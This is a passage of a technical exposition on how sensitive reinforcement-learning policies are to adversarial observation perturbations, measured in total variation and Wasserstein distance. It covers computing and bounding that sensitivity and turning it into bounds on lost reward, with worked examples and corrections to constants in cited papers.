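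Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes no difference to the bound on cost, since $W_1$ grows tenfold and the Lipschitz constant shrinks tenfold. Changing the coordinates relative to each other does make a difference. Suppose the cost changes by at most 1 per radian and 0.01 per metre per second, and an attack changes only the speed, by 5 metres per second. The cost can change by at most 0.05. With Euclidean distance in the original units, $W_1$ is 5 and the Lipschitz constant is about 1, so the bound is about 5, a hundred times too large. With the ground distance

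$$d(a,a') = |\text{difference in angle}| + 0.01\,|\text{difference in speed}|,$$

$W_1$ is 0.05, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the bound is 0.05.

Choosing such weights requires some knowledge of how much each coordinate affects the cost. KL between Gaussian policies has built-in weights, since it divides the shift in each coordinate by that coordinate's noise, but a policy is not necessarily noisiest in the coordinates where errors raise the cost least.

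The ground distance also affects the diameter bound. If each of 16 joint commands lies between $-1$ and 1, the diameter is 8 in Euclidean distance but only 2 if the distance between two actions is their largest difference in any joint. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) makes the same observation about the weights of neural networks, where the Euclidean diameter can be arbitrarily large. A smaller diameter may not improve the bound on cost, because the Lipschitz constant can grow by the same factor. If errors in every joint add to the cost, a cost that changes by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance can change by up to 4 per unit of the largest-difference distance, since a change of 1 in all 16 joints has Euclidean length 4. Values of $W_1$ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same ground distance, and a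 bound on cost must use the same one for $W_1$ and the Lipschitz constant.

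## Policy sensitivity and how it is computed

A distance such as TV or $W_1$ compares two action distributions. Describing a whole policy with one number also requires choosing which observations to compare and how to combine the results over states. These choices can change which of two policies counts as more sensitive.

### Sensitivity at a state, on average and globally

Let $D$ be either TV or $W_1$. The sensitivity of a policy at a state $s$ is the largest distance that a permitted observation can produce:

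$$S_D(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) measures this quantity in TV and averages it over the states that the policy visits with clean inputs. The average sensitivity is then $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\, S_D(s)$.

Both numbers depend on the budget $\epsilon$. A Lipschitz constant is instead a rate, the distance between action distributions per unit of change in the observation. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, define a local constant, which covers observations within $\epsilon$ of $s$, and a global one, which covers all pairs of observations:

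$$L_D^\epsilon(s) = \sup_{0 < \|\hat{s}-s\| \le \epsilon} \frac{D(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}))}{\|\hat{s}-s\|}, \qquad L_D = \sup_{s \ne s'} \frac{D(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid s'))}{\|s-s'\|}.$$

It follows that $S_D(s) \le \epsilon L_D^\epsilon(s) \le \epsilon L_D$. A small global constant $L_D$ therefore guarantees a small sensitivity in every state, but if $L_D$ is large, the sensitivity in a given state can be either small or large.

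Suppose a car spends equal time at every distance from 0 to 4 metres from a wall, and its reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. Compare four policies, where $-1$ is full left and $+1$ is full right:

- **Sharp switch:** the car steers full left or full right, and the probability of right rises from 0 to 1 between 2.00 and 2.01 metres.
- **Zigzag:** the car steers full left or full right, and the probability of right rises from 0 to 1 over the first metre, falls back to 0 over the second, and repeats.
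- **Small jump:** the car steers full left or full right, and the probability of right is 0.50 below 2 metres and 0.51 above.
- **Smooth steering:** the car always steers by 0.1 times its reading minus 2 metres.

| Policy | Global TV constant (per metre) | Largest TV sensitivity | Average TV sensitivity | Largest $W_1$ sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp switch | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Zigzag | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
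| Small jump | infinite | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Smooth steering | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The sharp switch has a hundred times the zigzag's global constant but only half its average sensitivity, because the car is rarely near the switch. The small jump has an infinite constant, although an attack changes the car's action at most once in a hundred steps. Smooth steering has the highest possible sensitivity in TV but the lowest of the four in $W_1$.

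The average can also understate the risk, because it weights states by how often the car visits them with clean readings. An attacker may be able to push the car towards the two-metre mark and keep it there.

The slope of the policy at a single point is even less informative. At 1.95 metres, the sharp switch has slope zero, yet a reading of 2.05 reverses the steering completely. The local constant does reflect the switch, since a reading of 2.01 changes TV by 1 over 0.06 metres, or about 17 per metre. Multiplying this rate by the budget of 0.1 gives 1.7, while the actual sensitivity is 1, so $\epsilon L_D^\epsilon(s)$ can overstate the sensitivity.

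Trained policies can have sharp switches too. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained an ordinary network to swing a pendulum upright. The resulting policy's torque changes sign abruptly across narrow boundaries in the space of angles and speeds. This is optimal with perfect measurements, but near a boundary a small measurement error can produce a very different torque.

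### Deterministic and Gaussian policies

For a deterministic policy, the $W_1$ constant is the Lipschitz constant of the network that outputs the action. The TV sensitivity is 0 if no permitted observation changes the action, and 1 otherwise.

For a policy that takes the highest-scoring of a few discrete actions, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, call the budget at which TV jumps from 0 to 1 the robust radius. It is the distance from $s$ to the nearest observation that changes the action. If each score has Lipschitz constant $L$, an error of size $\delta$ can shrink the gap between the best and second-best scores by at most $2L\delta$, so the radius is at least the gap divided by $2L$. Nie and colleagues build their networks so that $L = 1$, which makes this lower bound half the gap between the top two output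 scores.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the $W_1$ sensitivity is the largest shift $\Delta$ in the mean action, and the TV sensitivity is $2\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma) - 1$. The slope of this expression in $\Delta/\sigma$ is the standard normal density at $\Delta/2\sigma$, which is highest at zero, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$. So

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \approx 0.4\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

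for every shift, with near equality for small ones. If the mean has Lipschitz constant $L$, the policy's $W_1$ constant is $L$ and its TV constant is about $0.4L/\sigma$. Pedley and colleagues use the same formula, with the smallest standard deviation in any direction when the spreads differ.

Zhang and colleagues give a different factor in their Theorem 6, where the TV between two such Gaussians is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Delta/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,\Delta/\sigma$, for small shifts. For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives 0.40, while the exact TV is 0.197. The values differ because the proof integrates the absolute difference of the densities without halving it. Elsewhere in the paper, Pinsker's inequality and the bound on lost reward use the halved TV, so inserting Theorem 6 into the reward bound makes it twice as large as necessary. The bound remains valid for small shifts, and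 the factor hardly matters in training because a tunable weight multiplies the whole term.

Wu and colleagues make a more serious error for Gaussian policies, where they bound TV by KL without a square root. This bound fails when the mean shifts by less than about 0.78 standard deviations. At half a standard deviation, for example, TV is 0.197 but KL is 0.125. Their final constant also grows with the policy's variance, whereas the true TV constant shrinks. They include the Gaussian case only for completeness, and their experiments don't use it.

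These formulas all assume that the spread does not depend on the observation. If a perturbation does not change the mean but doubles the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2, TV is 0.32 and $W_1$ is 0.08. A network that outputs both a mean and a spread therefore needs a bound on both.

### Softmax policies

With a finite set of actions, a network usually outputs a score $z_i$, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

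$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two actions, the policy depends only on the difference $u = z_1 - z_2$. The probability of the first action is $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and its slope in $u$, $p(1-p)$, is at most $1/4$. TV is therefore at most a quarter of the change in $u$.

The same argument works for any number of actions. Let $H$ be the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative. The perturbation multiplies each weight $e^{z_i}$ by some factor, and the largest factor is $e^H$ times the smallest. For any set of actions $E$, the odds of $E$ therefore change by a factor of at most $e^H$, just as if the only two actions were "in $E$" and "not in $E$". The probability changes most when the log-odds go from $-H/2$ to $H/2$, which gives

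$$\mathrm{TV} \le \tanh(H/4) \le H/4.$$

*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) gives this bound for general distributions, where $H$ is the range of the log-ratio between the two distributions.

The constant in a Lipschitz bound depends on how one measures the change in the logits, $\Delta z$. $H$ is at most the sum of the absolute changes, at most $\sqrt{2}$ times their Euclidean length, and at most twice the largest absolute change. Hence

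$$\mathrm{TV} \le \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{4}\|\Delta z\|_2, \qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta z\|_\infty.$$

None of these constants can be smaller. If two logits are equal and a perturbation raises one by a tiny $t$ and lowers the other by $t$, TV and the right-hand side of each inequality are both about $t/2$.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, derives the first bound from the matrix of derivatives. The absolute values in column $i$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $1/2$. The sum of absolute changes in probability is therefore at most half the sum of absolute changes in the logits, and TV is at most a quarter of it. Nair proves that the constant $1/2$ holds for any $\ell_p$ norm, provided the same norm is used for logits and probabilities. Most earlier papers assumed 1, and one reported $1/4$.

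The two-action case exposes problems in two published constants for policies. One is from Pedley and colleagues, who state that TV is at most $1/4$ of the Euclidean change in the logits. If the logits move from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.1, -0.1)$, the Euclidean change is 0.141, so their bound is 0.035, but the actual TV is 0.050. The correct constant is $\sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.354$. Their $1/4$ would be right if only one logit could change. The error does not affect their experiments, which use Gaussian policies, or their argument that removing weights from a network cannot worsen the bound, which works with any constant.

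Wu and colleagues' constant is valid but very loose. For $m$ actions, they bound TV by $m^2/2$ times the largest logit change. The constant is 2 for two actions, four times the best possible value of $1/2$, and 162 for the 18 actions of an Atari game. If the largest logit change is 0.01, the bound for 18 actions is 1.62, which is useless because TV cannot exceed 1, while the sharp bound is 0.005. The constant is loose because they bound every entry of the derivative matrix by 1 and then introduce another factor of $m$ when they switch norms.

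### More random policies

Doubling a Gaussian policy's standard deviation roughly halves its TV sensitivity for small shifts in the mean, because the action distributions for the original and perturbed inputs overlap more. The mean still shifts by the same amount, so the $W_1$ sensitivity doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the actions of deterministic policies to make the total variation (TV) distance meaningful. The distance then depends on how much noise they add, so a low TV sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing the policy's spread.

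With a finite set of actions, randomness also affects $W_1$. Many softmax policies multiply the logits by an inverse temperature $\lambda$, and a lower $\lambda$ makes the policy more random. The constants above all scale with $\lambda$, and $W_1$ is at most the diameter times TV, so lowering $\lambda$ also lowers the bound on $W_1$. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy chooses uniformly at random, and its sensitivity is zero in both TV and $W_1$.

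Nair checked the scaling on untrained policies for two simple tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, by perturbing the logits in 25,000 visited states. The measured constants rose in proportion to $\lambda$. For the pole task, which has two actions, the measured value reached 1.9996 at $\lambda = 4$, against a theoretical maximum of 2. The test covered only the softmax and did not measure how far an error in the observation moves the logits.

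Raising $\lambda$ makes a softmax policy more sensitive near ties between actions, but usually less sensitive far from them. If the log-odds between two actions move from 0.5 to $-0.5$, TV is 0.245. If they move from 4.6 to 3.6, TV is only 0.017, because the policy takes the same action at least 97% of the time both before and after the change. Raising $\lambda$ can therefore raise the global constant while lowering the average sensitivity.

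### Searching for the largest action change

The formulas so far reduce the problem to finding how far a permitted observation can move a network's mean action or logits. Computing this distance exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds on it.

Take a small network with one input $x$, the car's reading in metres, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 2.5), \qquad \mu = h_1 - 6h_2.$$

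The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks. If the true distance is 2 metres and the budget is 1 metre, the reading $x$ lies between 1 and 3 metres, and the clean output is $\mu = 2$. As $x$ increases, $\mu$ rises from 1 at $x = 1$ to 2.5 at $x = 2.5$, then falls to 0 at $x = 3$. The largest change from the clean output is therefore 2, at $x = 3$.

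The action change at any permitted observation is a lower bound on the sensitivity, and gradient ascent is the usual way to search for a large one. Each step follows the gradient of the action change with respect to the observation, then moves the observation back into $B(s)$ if it has left. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack uses this method to maximise the KL between the clean and perturbed action distributions. For Gaussian policies with a fixed spread, TV increases with KL, so the same observation also maximises TV. The largest $W_1$ may occur at a different observation if some action coordinates are noisier than others.

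A gradient search that starts at the clean observation never moves, because the squared change in the mean is at its minimum of zero there and so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step, a method known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and find that ten steps are enough for training.

The result still depends on where the search starts. In the small network, a search without noise that starts just below 2 metres ends at 1 metre, where the action changes by 1. One that starts just above 2 metres stops at the peak at 2.5 metres, where the action changes by only 0.5. Only starting points above 2.6 metres lead to the true maximum. A random start has a 20% chance of being in that range, so five random starts find the maximum 67% of the time and twenty find it 99% of the time. For an image with thousands of pixels, nobody knows how many starts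 would be enough.

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so taking ten steps from each of twenty starts requires 200 forward and 200 backward passes per state. Policy networks are often small, and Zhang and colleagues found that simulating the environment took most of the training time in many tasks anyway. Wu and colleagues instead train a second network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation. Once trained, this network needs only one forward pass per state, but the result is also only a lower bound.

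This search is close to calculating the local Lipschitz constant, but not exactly the same, as Barbara and colleagues describe it, because the constant divides the change in action by the distance between the observations. For the sharp switch at 1.95 metres, every reading from 2.01 to 2.05 gives the largest change, but only 2.01 gives the largest ratio. Barbara and colleagues estimate a global constant from below by maximising the ratio over both the starting observation and the perturbation. Neither search takes costs into account, so the largest change in action may not be the most harmful.

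### Upper bounds from the network's weights

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. ReLU has constant 1, so only the weight matrices affect the product. If one measures changes by their largest coordinate, a matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute weights, which Wu and colleagues use. If one uses Euclidean length, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

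In the small network, each hidden unit has an input weight of 1, so the first layer's constant is 1. The output weights are 1 and $-6$, so the second layer's constant is 7. The product is 7, so with a budget of 1 metre the action can change by at most 7. The Euclidean version gives $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{37} \approx 8.6$. The steepest actual slope is 5, where both units are active.

The product is too large because it assumes that each layer receives the input it amplifies most. The second layer amplifies most when $h_1$ and $h_2$ move in opposite directions, but here a higher reading never lowers either of them. Such overestimates multiply across layers, so a factor of 1.4 at each of ten layers becomes a factor of about 29.

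Even so, the method takes little compute, since one calculation from the weights covers every state. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, as Barbara and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. They judge an upper bound by its tightness, which is the constant found by gradient search divided by the bound. This ratio is often very small for networks that control each layer's spectral norm separately.

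Pedley and colleagues propose a tighter local bound from the network's derivatives at the state. If the derivative matrix has norm $J$ and changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, an error of length $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $J\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2$. This bound suits smooth networks, but a ReLU network's derivatives jump, so no finite $\beta$ exists unless the error budget is small enough to avoid every jump. In the small network, the slope at 2 metres is 1, so treating the network as linear with a budget of 1 metre gives a change of 1, half the true value. With a budget of 0.5 metres, the reading doesn't pass 2.5 metres, and the linear estimate of 0.5 is exact.

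The norm in the bound must also match the norm in the budget. For the simulated humanoid robot that Zhang and colleagues use, an observation has 376 coordinates, and the budget is 0.075 for each. A Euclidean Lipschitz constant must therefore be multiplied by $0.075\sqrt{376} \approx 1.45$ instead of 0.075.

### Interval propagation and convex relaxation

Following the set of permitted observations through the network gives tighter bounds. Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit. For readings between 1 and 3 metres, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The output $h_1 - 6h_2$ therefore lies between $1 - 3 = -2$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. The clean output is 2, so the change is at most 4. The largest change is actually 2. The bound is too large because the lower limit combines $h_1 = 1$, which requires a reading of 1 metre, with $h_2 = 0.5$, which requires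 a reading of 3 metres.

Convex relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. It replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with a convex region that contains it. Between 1 and 3 metres, $h_2$ is never below 0 and never above the straight line $(x-1)/4$, which joins its values at the two ends. So

$$\mu \ge x - \tfrac{6}{4}(x-1) = 1.5 - 0.5x \ge 0, \qquad \mu \le x \le 3.$$

The true range of $\mu$ is from 0 to 2.5. The relaxation's upper bound is slightly loose, but its lower bound is exact, and the largest change occurs at the lower bound. Larger networks have many units that may or may not be active within the budget, and each can add some slack.

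The table collects the results. Its last column treats $\mu$ as the mean of a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 2.

| Method | What it gives | Change in mean action ($W_1$) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from 2.1 metres | Lower bound | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Gradient search from 1.9 metres | Lower bound | 1 | 0.20 |
| Gradient search from 2.8 metres | Lower bound | 2 | 0.38 |
| Exact calculation | True value | 2 | 0.38 |
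| Convex relaxation | Upper bound | 2 | 0.38 |
| Interval propagation | Upper bound | 4 | 0.68 |
| True global Lipschitz constant | Upper bound | 5 | 0.79 |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | 7 | 0.92 |

For a softmax policy, one bounds the change in the logits instead. If a relaxation bounds the change in every logit between $-0.2$ and $0.3$, then $H$ is at most 0.5 and TV is at most $\tanh(0.125) \approx 0.12$.

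According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, but its bounds are very loose. They combine it with linear relaxation, which gives considerably tighter bounds and can take as little as three times the computation of a forward pass. The tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. All of these methods have to run again for every state.

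The upper and lower bounds can remain far apart for large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for the video game Pong using gradient attacks on its observations. A ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 left the policy's score at the maximum of 21, but their relaxation could not prove that any action would stay the same. Because the policy is deterministic, the upper bound on TV was therefore 1 in every state. The attack may still have changed some actions, since not every change lowers the score.

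To estimate the average sensitivity, one runs the policy with clean inputs and applies both a search and a relaxation in each visited state. Apart from sampling error, the average sensitivity lies between the averages of the two results. An upper bound on the largest sensitivity over all states requires a global constant or a relaxation over the whole range of observations, because the worst state may not be among those visited.

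### Policies that can only be sampled

One can estimate $W_1$ from samples of a policy's actions, even if one cannot compute their probabilities. For a single action coordinate, one draws $n$ actions for each of the two observations, sorts both lists, and averages the distances between actions of equal rank. With several coordinates, finding the pairing with the smallest average distance requires solving the linear program mentioned earlier.

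The estimate is biased upwards, because two samples differ even when the policies are identical. For two samples of 100 actions each from the same Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the estimate averages about 0.018, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.05 but not one of 0.005. With 10,000 actions per sample, the average falls to about 0.002. The bias shrinks far more slowly in many dimensions. For a robot with 16 joints, it falls roughly as $n^{-1/16}$, so a hundred times as many actions reduce it by only a quarter.

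Two bounds on $W_1$ avoid most of this difficulty. The distance between the mean actions is a lower bound. If one can feed the policy the same random numbers for both observations, the average distance between the paired actions is an upper bound, because this pairing is one possible coupling. The two bounds are equal for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. They can be far apart for a policy that goes left or right around an obstacle, because the mean may barely move while many individual actions switch sides.

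Sampling also complicates the search for the worst observation. If one estimates $W_1$ at a thousand candidate observations and keeps the largest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. Estimating $W_1$ again at the chosen observation with fresh actions removes this selection effect, but not the bias from finite samples.

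## Cost bounds from total variation distance

An attack that changes the action distribution by a small total variation (TV) distance can add only a little to the expected cost of one action. But the agent acts at every step, and an early mistake can change every later state. The performance difference lemma gives the total effect exactly, and TV bounds on the cost gap replace its terms with larger but simpler ones.

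### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage of an action $a$ is the extra expected cost of taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start, so a positive advantage is bad when the aim is to minimise costs. The average advantage over actions drawn from $\pi$ is zero.

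Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with the same starting states satisfy

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The states and actions come from $\pi'$, but the advantages are those of $\pi$.

To prove it, follow $\pi'$ from a starting state $s_0$ and consider the sum

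$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big[\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

Each $V^\pi(s_t)$ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if costs are bounded, only $-V^\pi(s_0)$ remains. Its expectation is $-J(\pi)$. Adding the discounted costs of $\pi'$ gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

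Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the expression in round brackets has expected value $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$, the advantage. Summing the state distributions at each time $t$ with weights $\gamma^t$ gives the visitation distribution times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

We can check the lemma on the car whose sensor reads one metre too high. In the centre, the car moves towards the wall, which has an advantage of $0.99 - 0 = 0.99$. A metre off-centre, it goes straight. Returning at once, as the clean policy would, has a total cost of 1, and going straight first has a total cost of 1.99, so the advantage is again 0.99. The average advantage is therefore 0.99, and the lemma gives a cost gap of $100 \times 0.99 = 99$, as before.

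### From advantages to a bound

Now let $\pi'$ be the attacked policy $\pi_\nu$, and write $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ for the TV between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. Because $\pi$'s own advantages average to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\nu}[A^\pi(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\nu}[Q^\pi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)] \le \big(\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big)\,\mathrm{TV}(s).$$

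The inequality is the one for bounded costs, with the Q-function as the cost.

Suppose every cost is between $-1$ and 1. Then every total discounted cost is between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the Q-function varies by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. If $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is at most $d$ in every state (without a superscript, $d$ is a number and not a visitation distribution), the lemma gives

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

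One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the number of steps at which the agent may choose differently, and the other accounts for how long the consequences of one choice may last.

### Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues published a bound of this form for the worst adversary. With $C$ for the largest absolute cost, their Theorem 5 is

$$\max_s\big\{\overline{V}^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s)\big\} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] C\, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

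The proof relies on a theorem from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017). *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses it to compare the current policy with the next one during training, so that an update doesn't break a limit on the policy's costs. The theorem holds for any two policies, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to the clean policy and the attacked one.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs between $-1$ and 1, the constant is $2 \times (1 + 9{,}900) = 19{,}802$. The total cost always lies between $-100$ and 100, so two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if TV is below $200/19{,}802 \approx 0.0101$ in every state. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 0.1 by 0.05 gives a TV of 0.197, about twenty times this threshold.

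The constant should in fact be slightly larger. Achiam and colleagues' theorem has two terms, and the first has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that is missing where Zhang and colleagues restate it. With this factor, the constant becomes

$$2\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] = \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

the same as in the direct derivation. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 20,000 instead of 19,802, which hardly matters. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 8 instead of 6.

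Nie and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to restate the theorem in terms of KL divergence. Their bound is $\sqrt{2}\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\,C$ times the square root of the largest KL divergence, and it is missing the same factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the KL divergence must be below about 0.0002 in every state for the bound to be informative.

### The coupling bound

Both versions of the constant give bounds far above 200 when the TV distance is large. A coupling argument avoids this. A clean agent and an attacked agent start in the same state, and at each step their actions are drawn jointly, using the coupling that makes the two actions most likely to match. While the agents are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most $d$. If they choose the same action, they can share the same random transition and so reach the same next state.

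The probability that they have agreed at every step up to and including step $t$ is therefore at least $(1-d)^{t+1}$. Until they disagree, their costs are equal. From then on, the costs differ by at most 2 per step. Hence

$$\text{cost gap} \le \sum_{t \ge 0} 2\gamma^t\big[1 - (1-d)^{t+1}\big] = \frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)}.$$

This bound rises with $d$ and equals $2/(1-\gamma)$ at $d = 1$, so it never exceeds the largest possible gap. It also holds for an adversary with memory, since the probability of disagreement at each step is at most $d$ regardless of what happened before. Kakade and Langford use the same kind of argument for a policy that occasionally takes its action from a second policy, and the denominator of their bound has the same form.

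With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs between $-1$ and 1, the bounds compare as follows.

| TV in every state | Theorem 5 as printed | With the missing factor | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.05 | 990 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 0.197 | 3,901 | 3,940 | 192 |
| 1 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 200 |

At a TV of 0.01, the coupling bound is about half the largest possible gap, while the other two bounds have just become useless. At a TV of 0.197, however, the coupling bound is 96% of the largest possible gap, so it is too loose to be useful for the Gaussian policy above.

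The coupling bound is the best possible given only $d$, $\gamma$ and the range of costs. Suppose a car has two states, "road" and "ditch". Staying on the road costs $-1$ per step. Steering off it costs 1 and puts the car in the ditch, where it stays at a cost of 1 per step. The policy never steers off when it observes "road", but does so with probability $d$ when it observes "ditch". An adversary that shows "ditch" while the car is on the road therefore makes it leave with probability $d$ at each step. The cost at step $t$ is then $-1$ with probability $(1-d)^{t+1}$ and 1 otherwise, so the cost gap equals the coupling bound.

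The same example is a counterexample to Theorem 5 as printed. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the gap is 0.73, but the printed bound is 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the printed bound fails only when $d$ is below about 0.0001, and the gap then exceeds it by at most 1%.

The example also shows why the simple bound of $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$ is too large. At $d = 0.01$, the attacked car spends only about half its discounted time on the road. Further errors make no difference once the car is in the ditch, but the simple bound still includes them.

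### Dependence on the horizon

With $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, the coupling bound is

$$\frac{2dH^2}{1 + \gamma dH}.$$

$dH$ is roughly the expected number of steps within the horizon at which the agent acts differently. When $dH$ is well below 1, the bound grows with the square of the horizon. For $d = 0.001$, going from a horizon of 10 to one of 100 raises the bound from 0.198 to 18.2, a factor of 92. Once $dH$ is well above 1, the agent has almost certainly made a mistake early on, and the bound grows only in proportion to $H$, as the largest possible gap does.

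Episodes with a fixed number of steps behave in the same way. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* include the corresponding form of the lemma, in which the cost gap is the sum of the expected advantages at each step, without discounting. In an episode of $T$ steps with costs between $-1$ and 1, a mistake at the first step can affect all $T$ costs, one at the second step can affect $T-1$, and so on. The cost gap is therefore at most

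$$2d\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = d\,T(T+1).$$

With $d = 0.001$, this is 0.11 for 10 steps and 10.1 for 100.

The cost gap grows quadratically with the horizon only if a single mistake can do damage for the rest of the horizon, as in the ditch example. If the agent can recover quickly, the gap grows linearly. Suppose the sensor of the car in the lane reads one metre too high 1% of the time, independently at each step, and is correct otherwise. Each wrong reading has an advantage of 0.99, whether the car is in the centre or a metre off, so the cost gap is $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.99$. The car's costs are between 0 and 1, a range half as wide as in the table, so the coupling bound is 50.25. This is about 50 times the true gap because the bound also covers cases where the car can never correct a mistake.

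### Averages over states

Using the largest TV over all states can also make a bound much too large. Suppose an attack always changes a policy's action in one state and has no effect in any other. The largest TV is then 1, so neither Theorem 5 nor the coupling bound is useful. But if the clean policy rarely visits that state, the attacked agent usually behaves just like the clean one for a long time.

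The coupling shows how to take this into account. The probability that the two agents first disagree at step $k$ is at most the average of $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ over the states that the clean agent may be in at that step. A first disagreement at step $k$ adds at most $2\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted cost. Summing over $k$ gives

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\big].$$

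If the clean policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time in the fragile state, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $20{,}000 \times 0.001 = 20$.

This average is at most the policy's average sensitivity, which Pedley and colleagues use in the same way to bound the expected loss. They use the constant as printed in Theorem 5, so their bound is missing the same factor.

However, the same substitution is not safe in the performance difference lemma, which averages advantages over the attacked policy's states. For example, a robot is on a path beside a ledge, with a drop beyond the ledge. Being on the path or the ledge has no cost, and lying at the bottom has a cost of 1 per step forever. Under the clean policy, the robot stays on the path and would step back at once if it were on the ledge. An attack makes it step onto the ledge and then over the edge.

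Stepping onto the ledge has an advantage of zero, because the clean policy would recover from it at zero cost. The clean robot never visits the ledge, so the average advantage over its states is zero too. The attacked robot reaches the bottom after two steps, and the cost gap is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma) \approx 98$.

Achiam and colleagues add a penalty for this mismatch. Let $g(s)$ be the average advantage of the attacked policy's actions in state $s$. Then

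$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}[g(s)] + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s|g(s)|\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}[\mathrm{TV}(s)].$$

The penalty limits how far the change in actions can shift the visitation distribution and how much that shift can affect the gap. Since $g(s)$ also shrinks with TV, the penalty shrinks with the square of TV when the change in actions is small in every state. The first term is then a good estimate of the gap, and one can compute it from clean runs if the attack is known.

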